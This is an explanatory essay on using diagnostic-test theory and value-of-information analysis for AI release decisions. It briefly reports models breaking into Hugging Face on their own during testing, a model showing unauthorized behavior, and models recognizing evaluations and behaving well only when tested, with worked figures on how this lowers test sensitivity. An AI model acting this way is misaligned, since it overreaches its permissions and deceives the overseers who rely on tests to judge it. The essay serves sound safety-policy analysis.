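# What Kind of Safety Evidence AI Deployment Decisions Need

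## What a release decision has to weigh

An AI company with a new model can release it to everyone, release it with restrictions on who may use it and for what, hold it back, or run more tests before deciding. A regulator with the power to intervene faces the same choice. Neither knows for certain whether the model is dangerous. They have the results of safety tests, which sometimes miss a real danger and sometimes raise a false alarm.

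Two older bodies of theory apply to choices like this. The theory of diagnostic tests, familiar from medicine, describes how much an imperfect result should change a belief about a hidden condition. Value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory, is a way to judge whether a result is worth waiting for, given what the decision-maker would do without it. To use them, a company or regulator needs a list of the available actions and an estimate of how bad each would be if it turned out to be a mistake.

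### The available actions

OpenAI had to weigh most of these factors for one family of models in the late summer of 2026. In August, after internal evaluations of its upcoming model Astra, the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities and expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By early September, it had determined that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, but with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and limits on access. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the limits. At the end of the month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra,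 which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, says that a deployment decision concerns a system, meaning the model together with the controls around it. A model is therefore "dangerous" here if its risk in the planned release is above what is tolerable, and "acceptable" if it is below, so the same model can be dangerous in one release and acceptable in another. Controls can vary widely between releases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to partner organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Two months later it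 released two products built on one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, whose safeguards hand certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

### Two ways to be wrong

A company can release a dangerous model, or it can hold back an acceptable one. Different people pay for these mistakes.

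When a developer releases a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) names two of the feared outcomes, models that can hack companies and models that help someone develop a bioweapon. The victims may never have used the model. The developer may lose its reputation and face lawsuits, but it is unlikely to bear the whole loss.

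When a developer holds back an acceptable model, it loses sales, and would-be users lose whatever the model would have done for them. Those losses can include safety. Anthropic reports that the skills that make Mythos Preview useful to defenders could also speed up attacks if the model were broadly released, so every defender outside the partner program went without a tool that might have found holes in its own software. Restricting a model instead of withholding it can cause the same kind of loss on a smaller scale. Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with Fable 5, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model.

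Delay may also have wider drawbacks. In an essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues against stopping AI development altogether on the grounds that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. In the same essay, he announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He evidently thinks a pause of that length is worthwhile despite these drawbacks.

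A release decision should count everyone's losses. A delay immediately costs the developer money, while the harm from a bad release comes later and falls largely on other people, so a developer that counted only its own losses would probably release too readily. This differs from medicine, where the patient mostly bears the harm from both a missed disease and a needless treatment.

### What counts as evidence

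*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, sorts tests by the property they measure. Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers push it to its limit. Anthropic therefore runs its biology tests partly on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse, and reports the highest score from any version. Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave when nobody pushes it, for example whether it takes reckless shortcuts or oversteps its instructions.

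Safeguard tests check whether protections work against an attacker, which may be a user or the model itself. In red-teaming, testers act as the user and try to talk or trick the model into giving help that it should refuse. Grey and Segerie use the name "control evaluations" for tests of whether safety measures still work when the model tries to get around them.

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people by comparing a group that attempts a task with the model to a group that attempts it without. Anthropic had biology PhD graduates construct catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview, and all of their plans had critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. The results of these studies are hard to interpret because people differ so much. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points to a 2024 RAND Corporation study of biological attack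 planning in which participants' expertise was more likely than access to a language model to affect their success.

Before any outside release, a company can also collect records of its own staff working with the model. Anthropic drew on such reports from pilot use, and OpenAI built a simulation for GPT-6 Astra from more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, its coding tool. These records are closer to real work than a prepared question set, although a company's own engineers may not use a model as the public would.

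All of this evidence is indirect. Nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so testers measure something related, such as whether the model gives correct laboratory advice or shortens the planning. CSET therefore calls many of these measures proxies for the actual risk. One kind of evidence can also change the meaning of another. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) considers capability tests run before safeguards are in place together with tests run afterwards of the model's willingness to help. It argues that a model that agrees to help with an attack but lacks the ability may still be safe to deploy. If the model also has the ability, the willingness test alone would give the same result, but the company must strengthen its protections before any deployment.

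### The pass/fail gate

Many companies turn such evidence into a decision through a release gate, a rule fixed in advance that lets a model go ahead if it passes a test and otherwise blocks it or requires further measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a gate with two stages. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer must add protections. The developer then checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the planned deployment. The benchmark *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, reduces its results to a single top-level grade, which is explicitly meant to help nontechnical users with yes-or-no questions such as whether to release a system.

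A gate is quick to apply, and a company under commercial pressure will find a rule harder to argue around than a vague impression. But a gate treats the test result, the judgment of how good the evidence is, and the decision as one thing, while *R-BED* keeps them separate. A pass is weak evidence of safety without knowing how often the test passes dangerous models.

### How far a result should move a belief

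The theory of diagnostic tests describes a pass/fail test with two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability that the test fails a model that is dangerous. Specificity is the probability that it passes a model that is acceptable. (A fail is what a doctor would call a positive result.)

*Applications of Information Theory in Plant Disease Management* (Hughes, 2008) describes a forecast of potato blight in part of Washington State, based on weather records and the previous year's outbreaks. Researchers checked the forecast against 25 years of known outcomes. It correctly identified 11 of the 12 outbreak years, a sensitivity of 0.92, and 11 of the 13 years without outbreaks, a specificity of 0.85.

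The likelihood ratio combines these numbers into a measure of how much one result should count. It is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable:

- for a fail, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- for a pass, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and even a test that looks severe can have this ratio. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a red-teaming procedure that draws out harmful output 90 percent of the time from both high-risk and acceptable models. A company cannot use the result to tell which kind of model it has.

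The last ingredient is the prior probability, the probability of danger before the test. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior probability, the one that holds after the result. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Outbreaks occurred in about half of the years in the potato study, so the prior odds were about 1. A forecast of blight has a likelihood ratio of about 6, which makes the posterior odds about 6 and the probability of an outbreak about 86 percent.

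### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a finished model and puts the probability that it is dangerous in the planned release at 10 percent. To keep things simple it has only two actions, with these losses:

| | Model is dangerous | Model is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 0 |
| Hold back | 0 | 5 |

The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of the losses matters for the choice between these two actions. Here the ratio is 20, meaning that releasing a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as holding back an acceptable one. Assigning zero loss to holding back a dangerous model is optimistic, because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing.

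The developer's test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8 for a fail and 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 0.22 for a pass. The prior odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. After a fail, the odds are 0.111 × 8 = 0.89, a probability of about 47 percent. After a pass, they are 0.111 × 0.22 = 0.025, a probability of 2.4 percent.

Of a thousand such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 acceptable. The test would fail 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the acceptable ones, so slightly under half of the 170 models that fail would be dangerous. It would pass the other 20 dangerous models and 810 acceptable ones, so 2.4 percent of the 830 models that pass would be dangerous. The test is right in nearly nine cases out of ten, but most of the models it fails are acceptable because acceptable models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. Whether 2.4 percent is low enough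 for release depends on the losses, which determine the decision threshold. This threshold is the probability of danger above which holding a model back has the lower expected loss.

Suppose the same test is run on a second model with a prior of 1 percent, perhaps a small update to one that people have used for a year without trouble.

| Prior probability of danger | After a pass | After a fail |
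|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.4 percent | 47 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.2 percent | 7.5 percent |

Even after failing, the second model is less likely to be dangerous than the first was before testing. A rule that blocks every model that fails would treat the two failures the same.

Even practitioners who regularly interpret test results misjudge what a positive result means. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 primary-care practitioners about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease was 95 percent. The correct figure is 2 percent, because about fifty healthy people test positive for each sick person. In realistic cases,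 most of the error came from the practitioners' estimates before the test. They put the chance of pneumonia in a patient with a cough and a fever at 80 percent, when the evidence supported 25 to 42 percent. A release committee could easily spend its time on the quality of a test and miss a larger error in its estimate of the risk before testing.

### Where the medical analogy is weak

American clinicians order more than 14 billion tests a year, according to a figure cited by Morgan and colleagues, while AI companies release few frontier models, and each may differ in important ways from the last. Hughes could take a prior for blight from 25 years of harvests, but nobody has a comparable record of dangerous and acceptable AI models. The 10 percent in the example therefore has to come from judgment, and so do the sensitivity and specificity to some extent. Anthropic acknowledges that its capability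 assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgments. Even with plenty of patients, a test's measured accuracy can shift. Zettl and Hecker (2026), in *Bayes at the Bedside*, warn that a blood marker for multiple sclerosis can look better in studies that compare clearly active with clearly stable disease than it does among the doubtful cases doctors actually see.

There is also no agreed reference standard for checking the result of a safety evaluation, as a biopsy can check the result of a scan. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

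Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models increasingly learn to tell when someone is evaluating them, which a blood sample cannot do. If the dangerous models in the example recognized the test half the time and behaved well whenever they did, the test's sensitivity would drop from 0.80 to 0.40. A model that passed would then have a 6.9 percent probability of being dangerous, while the developer would believe the probability was 2.4 percent.

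## Setting the probability of danger at which to hold a model back

In the running example, a model that passes the test has a 2.4 percent probability of being dangerous if the test works as the developer believes, and 6.9 percent if dangerous models often recognize the test and behave well. The developer needs the decision threshold to judge whether either probability is low enough for release, and that threshold depends only on the two losses.

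### Deriving the threshold from the losses

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it causes a loss of 100 units if it is dangerous and none if it is acceptable, so the expected loss is 100p. Holding it back causes a loss of 5 units if it is acceptable and none if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is 5(1 − p). The developer should hold the model back when 100p is greater than 5(1 − p), which happens when p is above 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. It should therefore release the model if p is 2.4 percent and hold it back if p is 6.9 percent.

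With C_release for the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C_hold for the loss from holding back an acceptable one, the general rule is:

decision threshold = C_hold ÷ (C_hold + C_release)

The threshold equals 1 ÷ (1 + loss ratio), so it falls as the loss ratio rises. The table applies it to two results from the previous section: the first model after a pass, and the second model (with its prior of 1 percent) after a fail.

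| Loss ratio | Decision threshold | First model passes (2.4 percent) | Second model fails (7.5 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 percent | Release | Release |
| 20 | 4.8 percent | Release | Hold back |
| 100 | 1.0 percent | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | Hold back | Hold back |

At a ratio of 10, the developer should release a model that failed, and at 100 it should hold back one that passed.

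The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule in 1975 for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient is ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Here, holding a model back corresponds to treatment, so B is 100 and H is 5. Doctors follow a rough version of the rule by instinct. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

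Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula gives wrong results when the same outcome is counted in both the probability and the loss. A developer could easily make this mistake if it thinks few people would try to misuse its model. It can account for this in either the probability that the model is dangerous or the average loss from releasing a dangerous model. If it lowers both figures for this reason, it counts the rarity of misuse twice and sets the threshold too high.

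### Choosing the cut-off score

The decision threshold is a probability of danger, while the cut-off score is a mark on a particular test. Suppose the developer tests models on a set of hacking tasks, and a model fails if it completes 50% or more of them. A lower cut-off would catch more of the dangerous models but also fail more of the acceptable ones.

| Cut-off score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum of the two | Expected loss per model |
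|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 5.05 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 2.55 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve graphs this trade-off. It has one point for each possible cut-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis. A useless test gives a diagonal line, and a perfect one goes straight up to the top left corner. People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for the useless test and 1 for the perfect one. But Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no area is high enough to show that a test is useful, because the area doesn't account for the losses.

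McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) proposed using decision theory to choose the cut-off of a medical test. The reasoning is simple to follow along the curve. Lowering the cut-off slightly raises the sensitivity by some amount a and the false-alarm rate by some amount b. For each model tested, the change saves prior × a × C_release and costs (1 − prior) × b × C_hold. It is worth making as long as a ÷ b, which is the slope of the curve, is greater than:

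((1 − prior) ÷ prior) × (C_hold ÷ C_release)

In the example this is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. Between the cut-offs of 60 and 50 the slope is 0.05 ÷ 0.06 = 0.83, which is above 0.45, so the developer should lower the cut-off to 50. Between 50 and 40 the slope is only 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.40, so the developer should stop at 50. This cut-off also has the lowest expected loss in the last column of the table.

The slope of the curve at a score is also the likelihood ratio for that exact score. A model whose score has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 has posterior odds of danger of 0.111 × 0.45 = 0.05, or a probability of 4.8 percent. The ideal cut-off is therefore the score at which the probability of danger reaches the decision threshold.

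The best cut-off can still change while the decision threshold stays the same. The second model has a prior of 1 percent, so the slope at which to stop is 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, and the best of the four cut-offs is 60. The losses have not changed, so the decision threshold is still 4.8 percent. With a lower prior, it takes a worse score to reach that probability.

### Why not maximize sensitivity plus specificity?

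Many medical researchers choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, that cut-off is 60. For every thousand models tested, raising the cut-off from 50 to 60 would let through 54 more acceptable models, reducing losses by 270 units, but also five more dangerous ones, adding 500 units.

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that using the Youden index implicitly assumes a loss ratio of (1 − prior) ÷ prior. That is 9 for the first model and 99 for the second, although releasing a dangerous model is equally harmful in both cases. Smits remarks that an oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung cancer worse in a woman than in a man just because fewer women have the disease. The index gives the right cut-off only if the actual loss ratio happens to equal the assumed one. If developers do not yet know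 the losses or the prior, Smits advises measuring how well the test separates the two groups and leaving the cut-off for later.

### When people disagree about the losses

A release committee may never agree on a loss ratio. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar disagreement among doctors who use a statistical model to choose between conservative and advanced surgery for ovarian tumors. Many recommend advanced surgery when the probability of cancer is above 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. But the researchers consulted clinicians from several countries and found that reasonable thresholds ranged from 5 to 40 percent.

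Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves for this situation in 2006. A decision curve shows how good a test is for people with different thresholds, using a measure called net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's profit. The income is the number of sick patients found, the expenditure is the number of healthy patients treated, and the threshold sets the exchange rate between them:

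net benefit = sensitivity × prior − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior) × threshold odds

In the running example, the developer's test catches 8 dangerous models in every 100 and holds back 9 acceptable ones. At a loss ratio of 20, each acceptable model held back counts for one-twentieth of a dangerous model caught, so the net benefit is 8 − 9/20, or about 7.6 per 100 models. The test is as good as one that caught 7.6 dangerous models without a single false alarm. Two policies that need no test provide the comparison. Releasing every model has a net benefit of zero, and holding back every model has these values:

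| Loss ratio | Hold back every model | Hold back only models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Following the test is the best policy at any ratio between about 1.1 and 40. Committee members who favor ratios of 10 and 30 therefore don't need to agree on one, because both would release the model if it passed and hold it back if it failed. A member who favors 100 would hold the model back even if it passed, so the committee has to resolve that disagreement or find better evidence.

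### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Setting this probability requires a definition of "dangerous". In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare two ways to define it: risk thresholds, which limit the probability and size of harm, and capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do before the developer must add protections.

Other industries often use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, companies in many industries must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety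 gained.

The case for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm itself. A company could unknowingly set its capability thresholds for hacking and biology at very different levels of risk, whereas risk thresholds can measure both in expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues also observe that AI companies have mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and have paid less attention to how likely that is. A capability threshold set this way may be too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse the model cannot access it.

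But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company under pressure to release can choose assumptions that bring the estimate under the limit. Capability tests are less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions. This seems right for now, but setting the capability thresholds is still difficult, because somebody must work out how much harm a given capability would cause.

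### An attempt to calculate the harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to do this for cyberattacks. They divide cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems, and calculate for each:

expected harm = attacks attempted per year × probability of success × harm per success

The extra harm from AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. The baseline comes from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

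Their main case is a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and that the model adds 10 percent, or 5,000. They assume 60 percent of the added attacks succeed, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 trials. At $4 million per success, the extra harm is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers.

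They then multiply by a number that depends on the form of release. It is 1 for ordinary public access and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. For release to vetted customers, it varies with the attacker, from 0.001 for the least skilled to 0.09 for states, which can more easily pose as legitimate users.

| Form of release | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
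| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. To bring the totals below $1 billion, restrictions would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

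The paper describes its inputs as illustrative priors. The figures for the ten types were chosen to add up to $500 billion, and the multipliers for forms of release are not based on measurements. The paper also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. Its two ways of estimating the success rate for attacks on corporate networks give 60 percent and 8.4 percent.

The result of the simulated attack test also doesn't change whether public access is acceptable under this calculation. About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, so a model that never completed the attack would still cause $49.9 billion of extra harm, about fifty times the limit. The calculation is more useful for showing how much depends on the form of release and which measurements of access controls are missing.

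Anterola and colleagues recommend basing release decisions on a capability threshold rather than on the dollar figures. They propose that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least once in a fixed number of trials with a fixed computing budget. They defend this threshold by arguing that no model before 2026 had met it.

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but get no number. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so there is no record from which to estimate the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. An attacker would have to complete several stages, including planning, acquiring materials, producing a usable weapon and releasing it, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. AI now helps most with the stages that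 depend on information. If the physical stages remain very hard, even a large improvement in planning raises the overall chance only a little. But existing tests mostly measure the informational stages, and no test covers the whole chain in a form that other groups can repeat. Anterola and colleagues conclude that experts would first have to estimate AI's effect on each stage, especially the physical ones.

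### Can anyone put a price on catastrophe?

A loss ratio compares deaths with delayed products. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that this involves hard moral questions, such as how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations. They respond to the objection that nobody can make the comparison by arguing that companies already make it implicitly whenever they release a model. Working backwards through the threshold formula shows what a release implies about a company's judgment. A developer that releases a model with a 2.4 percent probability of danger is acting as if releasing a dangerous model were at most 40 times as bad as holding back an acceptable one, even if it prefers not to state the number.

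The developer also does not need an exact ratio. In the example it only has to decide whether the ratio is above or below 40, and people who disagree about the value of a life may still agree on that. This helps less when the defensible ratios fall on both sides of the point where the decision changes. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, a range from 20 to 1,000 would not be surprising, and it would not settle what to do if the model passes.

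A second objection concerns who chooses the losses. If the developer counted only a tenth of the harm from a bad release, because other people would bear the rest, its loss ratio would fall from 20 to 2 and its threshold would rise from 4.8 to 33 percent. Without a test result, it would then release the first model, whose prior is 10 percent, though it should hold that model back at a ratio of 20. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. They point to Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which to accept. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limits.

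This is a good reason to take the choice of losses away from developers, or at least to make them publish it, but a regulator could still use the formula with its own numbers. However, the formula adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. Starr noted that many people think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. A regulator who shares that view has to include it in the losses or set a separate limit on the risk to any one person, as many safety regulators do.

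The hardest objection to answer is that a very unlikely catastrophe can determine the result. Suppose that one in every ten thousand releases of a dangerous model led to a disaster costing a million units. This would add 100 to the average loss from such a release, doubling it. The loss ratio would rise to 40 and the threshold would fall to 2.4 percent, almost exactly the probability of danger after a pass. If the disaster followed one release in a thousand, the threshold would be about 0.5 percent, and the developer should hold the model back. The decision would depend on whether the rate was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, for an event that has never happened.

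Holding a model back can also have remote and terrible consequences, for example if defenders lack a tool that would have stopped a major attack. Including these consequences in C_hold reduces the imbalance, but there is no reason to expect the two sides to cancel out, and the estimates for both are guesses.

Regulators in other fields often set a maximum probability for very large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, so the Dutch regulator gives large accidents more weight than an expected-loss calculation would. There is no consensus on the right numbers, and the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in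 100 billion across industries and countries. A fixed limit prevents a company from arguing in each case that the benefits justify the risk. But a developer whose test leaves a 2.4 percent probability of danger cannot show that it meets a limit of one in a billion, so in practice it would have to restrict access or rely on a capability threshold.

A more modest precaution is to hold a model back even when its probability of being dangerous is somewhat below the calculated threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. In the running example, suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that its test works as measured and that dangerous models fool it half the time. The average sensitivity is then 0.60, and a model that passes has a 4.7 percent probability of being dangerous. This is just under the threshold of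 4.8 percent, so without a margin of safety the developer would release the model. With almost any margin, it would hold the model back until it knew more about how often dangerous models recognize the test.

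## Working out whether another test could change the decision

A developer that is unsure about a model can usually run another test, but testing costs money and, if the model is acceptable, delays its release. Value-of-information analysis compares this expense and delay with the losses the developer can expect the test to prevent. A test result prevents a loss only if it changes what the developer does.

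### The value of perfect information

In the running example, releasing the first model untested has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10 units, and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 units. Without a test, the developer should hold the model back.

With a flawless test, the developer would release the model if it was acceptable and hold it back if it was dangerous, losing nothing in either case. The expected loss would fall from 4.5 units to 0, so the expected value of perfect information is 4.5 units. No real test of this model can be worth more, so the developer can reject any testing plan that costs over 4.5 units without looking at its details.

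The idea goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In 1966 Ronald Howard illustrated it with a construction company bidding for a government contract, and calculated how much the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before making its own.

Both calculations here assume that the developer cares only about expected loss. A risk-averse company has to be more careful if, for example, its biology and hacking teams each calculate what a test is worth and compete for one budget. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that two standard measures of a test's value, the most a team should pay for the information and how much the information raises expected utility, can then rank the same two tests differently.

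### The value of an imperfect test

The developer's actual test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. If the developer follows the result, it can lose in two ways:

- a dangerous model passes: 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2.00
- an acceptable model fails: 0.90 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.45

The expected loss is 2.45, compared with 4.5 without the test. The test is therefore worth 2.05 units before its own cost and delay. Decision analysts call this the expected value of sample information, because such evidence usually comes from a sample. In general, with p for the prior:

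value of the test = loss of the best action without it − [p × (1 − sensitivity) × C_release + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C_hold]

If the formula gives a negative number, the value is zero, because the developer can ignore the result.

The second model has a prior of 1 percent. Without a test, the developer should release it, at an expected loss of 1. The test reduces the expected loss to about 0.7, so it is worth about 0.3. Moving the cut-off score to 60 raises the test's value for this model to about 0.55.

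The test catches dangerous models like the second that the developer would otherwise release, and it lets the developer release acceptable models like the first that it would otherwise hold back. Of a thousand models like the first, 810 acceptable ones now reach users, which reduces the loss by 4,050 units, but so do 20 dangerous ones, which adds 2,000. Testing therefore lowers the total loss for models like the first, even though it leads the developer to release some dangerous ones that it would otherwise have held back.

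### Tests that cannot change the decision

Suppose the test's sensitivity were only 0.50. The probability of danger after a pass would then be 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.81), or 5.8 percent. This is above the decision threshold of 4.8 percent, so the developer should hold the model back whether it passes or fails. The test therefore has no value for this decision, even though a pass nearly halves the probability of danger. Releasing the model after a pass would give an expected loss of 5.45, which is higher than the expected loss without testing.

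Doctors also sometimes skip a test when the result would not change what they do next. In the discussion of the forum post *Value of information four examples*, one commenter describes an elderly patient with classic symptoms of cancer. A simple test would have settled the question, but the doctors did not run it because she needed treatment for something else first. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) states that an evaluation is valuable to a company only if a repair depends on its result.

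The minimum useful sensitivity follows from the requirement that a pass must bring the odds of danger below C_hold ÷ C_release, which is 0.05:

0.111 × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ 0.90 < 0.05

This holds when the sensitivity is above 0.595. Improvements that leave it below that level add no value, while each percentage point above it is worth 0.1 units. Radner and Stiglitz (1984) pointed out that the value of information need not show diminishing returns, although *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how one measures the amount of information. For a developer, a half-funded test may therefore be worth far less than half as much as a fully funded one.

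The minimum also matters if dangerous models can recognize the test. If they do so half the time, the sensitivity is 0.40 and the test is worthless for the first model. If the developer thinks this is as likely as the test working as measured, the average sensitivity is 0.60 and the test is worth 0.05 units. A developer that could first find out which is true would follow the test if it worked as measured (expected loss 2.45) and hold the model back if it did not (4.5). Its average expected loss would be 3.475 instead of 4.45, so learning whether models recognize the test is worth about 0.98 units, nearly twenty times as much as the test result alone.

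A company could easily spend its budget on more test questions instead. Another commenter on the forum post cites the consultant Douglas Hubbard, who finds that businesses usually give the least attention to measuring what would be most valuable to know.

### The priors at which a test matters

If the prior is low enough, the developer should release the model even after a fail, and if it is high enough, the developer should hold the model back even after a pass. The original test has a likelihood ratio of 8 for a fail and 0.222 for a pass, so the two limits are:

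- lower limit: prior odds × 8 = 0.05, which gives a prior of 0.6 percent
- upper limit: prior odds × 0.222 = 0.05, which gives a prior of 18 percent

Pauker and Kassirer derived such limits for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the "testing threshold", treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment threshold", and test only if it is between the two. Likewise, the developer should skip this test and release below 0.6 percent, and skip it and hold back above 18 percent.

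The next table gives the expected loss of each policy.

| Prior | Release untested | Hold back untested | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 0.50 | 4.98 | 0.60 |
| 1 percent | 1.00 | 4.95 | 0.70 |
| 5 percent | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1.48 |
| 10 percent | 10.00 | 4.50 | 2.45 |
| 20 percent | 20.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 50 percent | 50.00 | 2.50 | 10.25 |

The test is worth most, about 3.3 units, when the prior equals the decision threshold, because the developer is then most likely to make a serious mistake without it.

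The cost of testing narrows, from both ends, the range of priors for which the test is worth running. If the test costs 1 unit, the range is 1.9 to 14 percent. At 2 units it is 3.1 to 10.2 percent, which only just includes the first model, and above 3.3 units the test isn't worth running at any prior. Part of this cost is delay. If the 5 units represent a year without an acceptable model, a one-month test costs about 0.4 units in delay whenever the model turns out to be acceptable.

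### Do AI models look for safety evidence?

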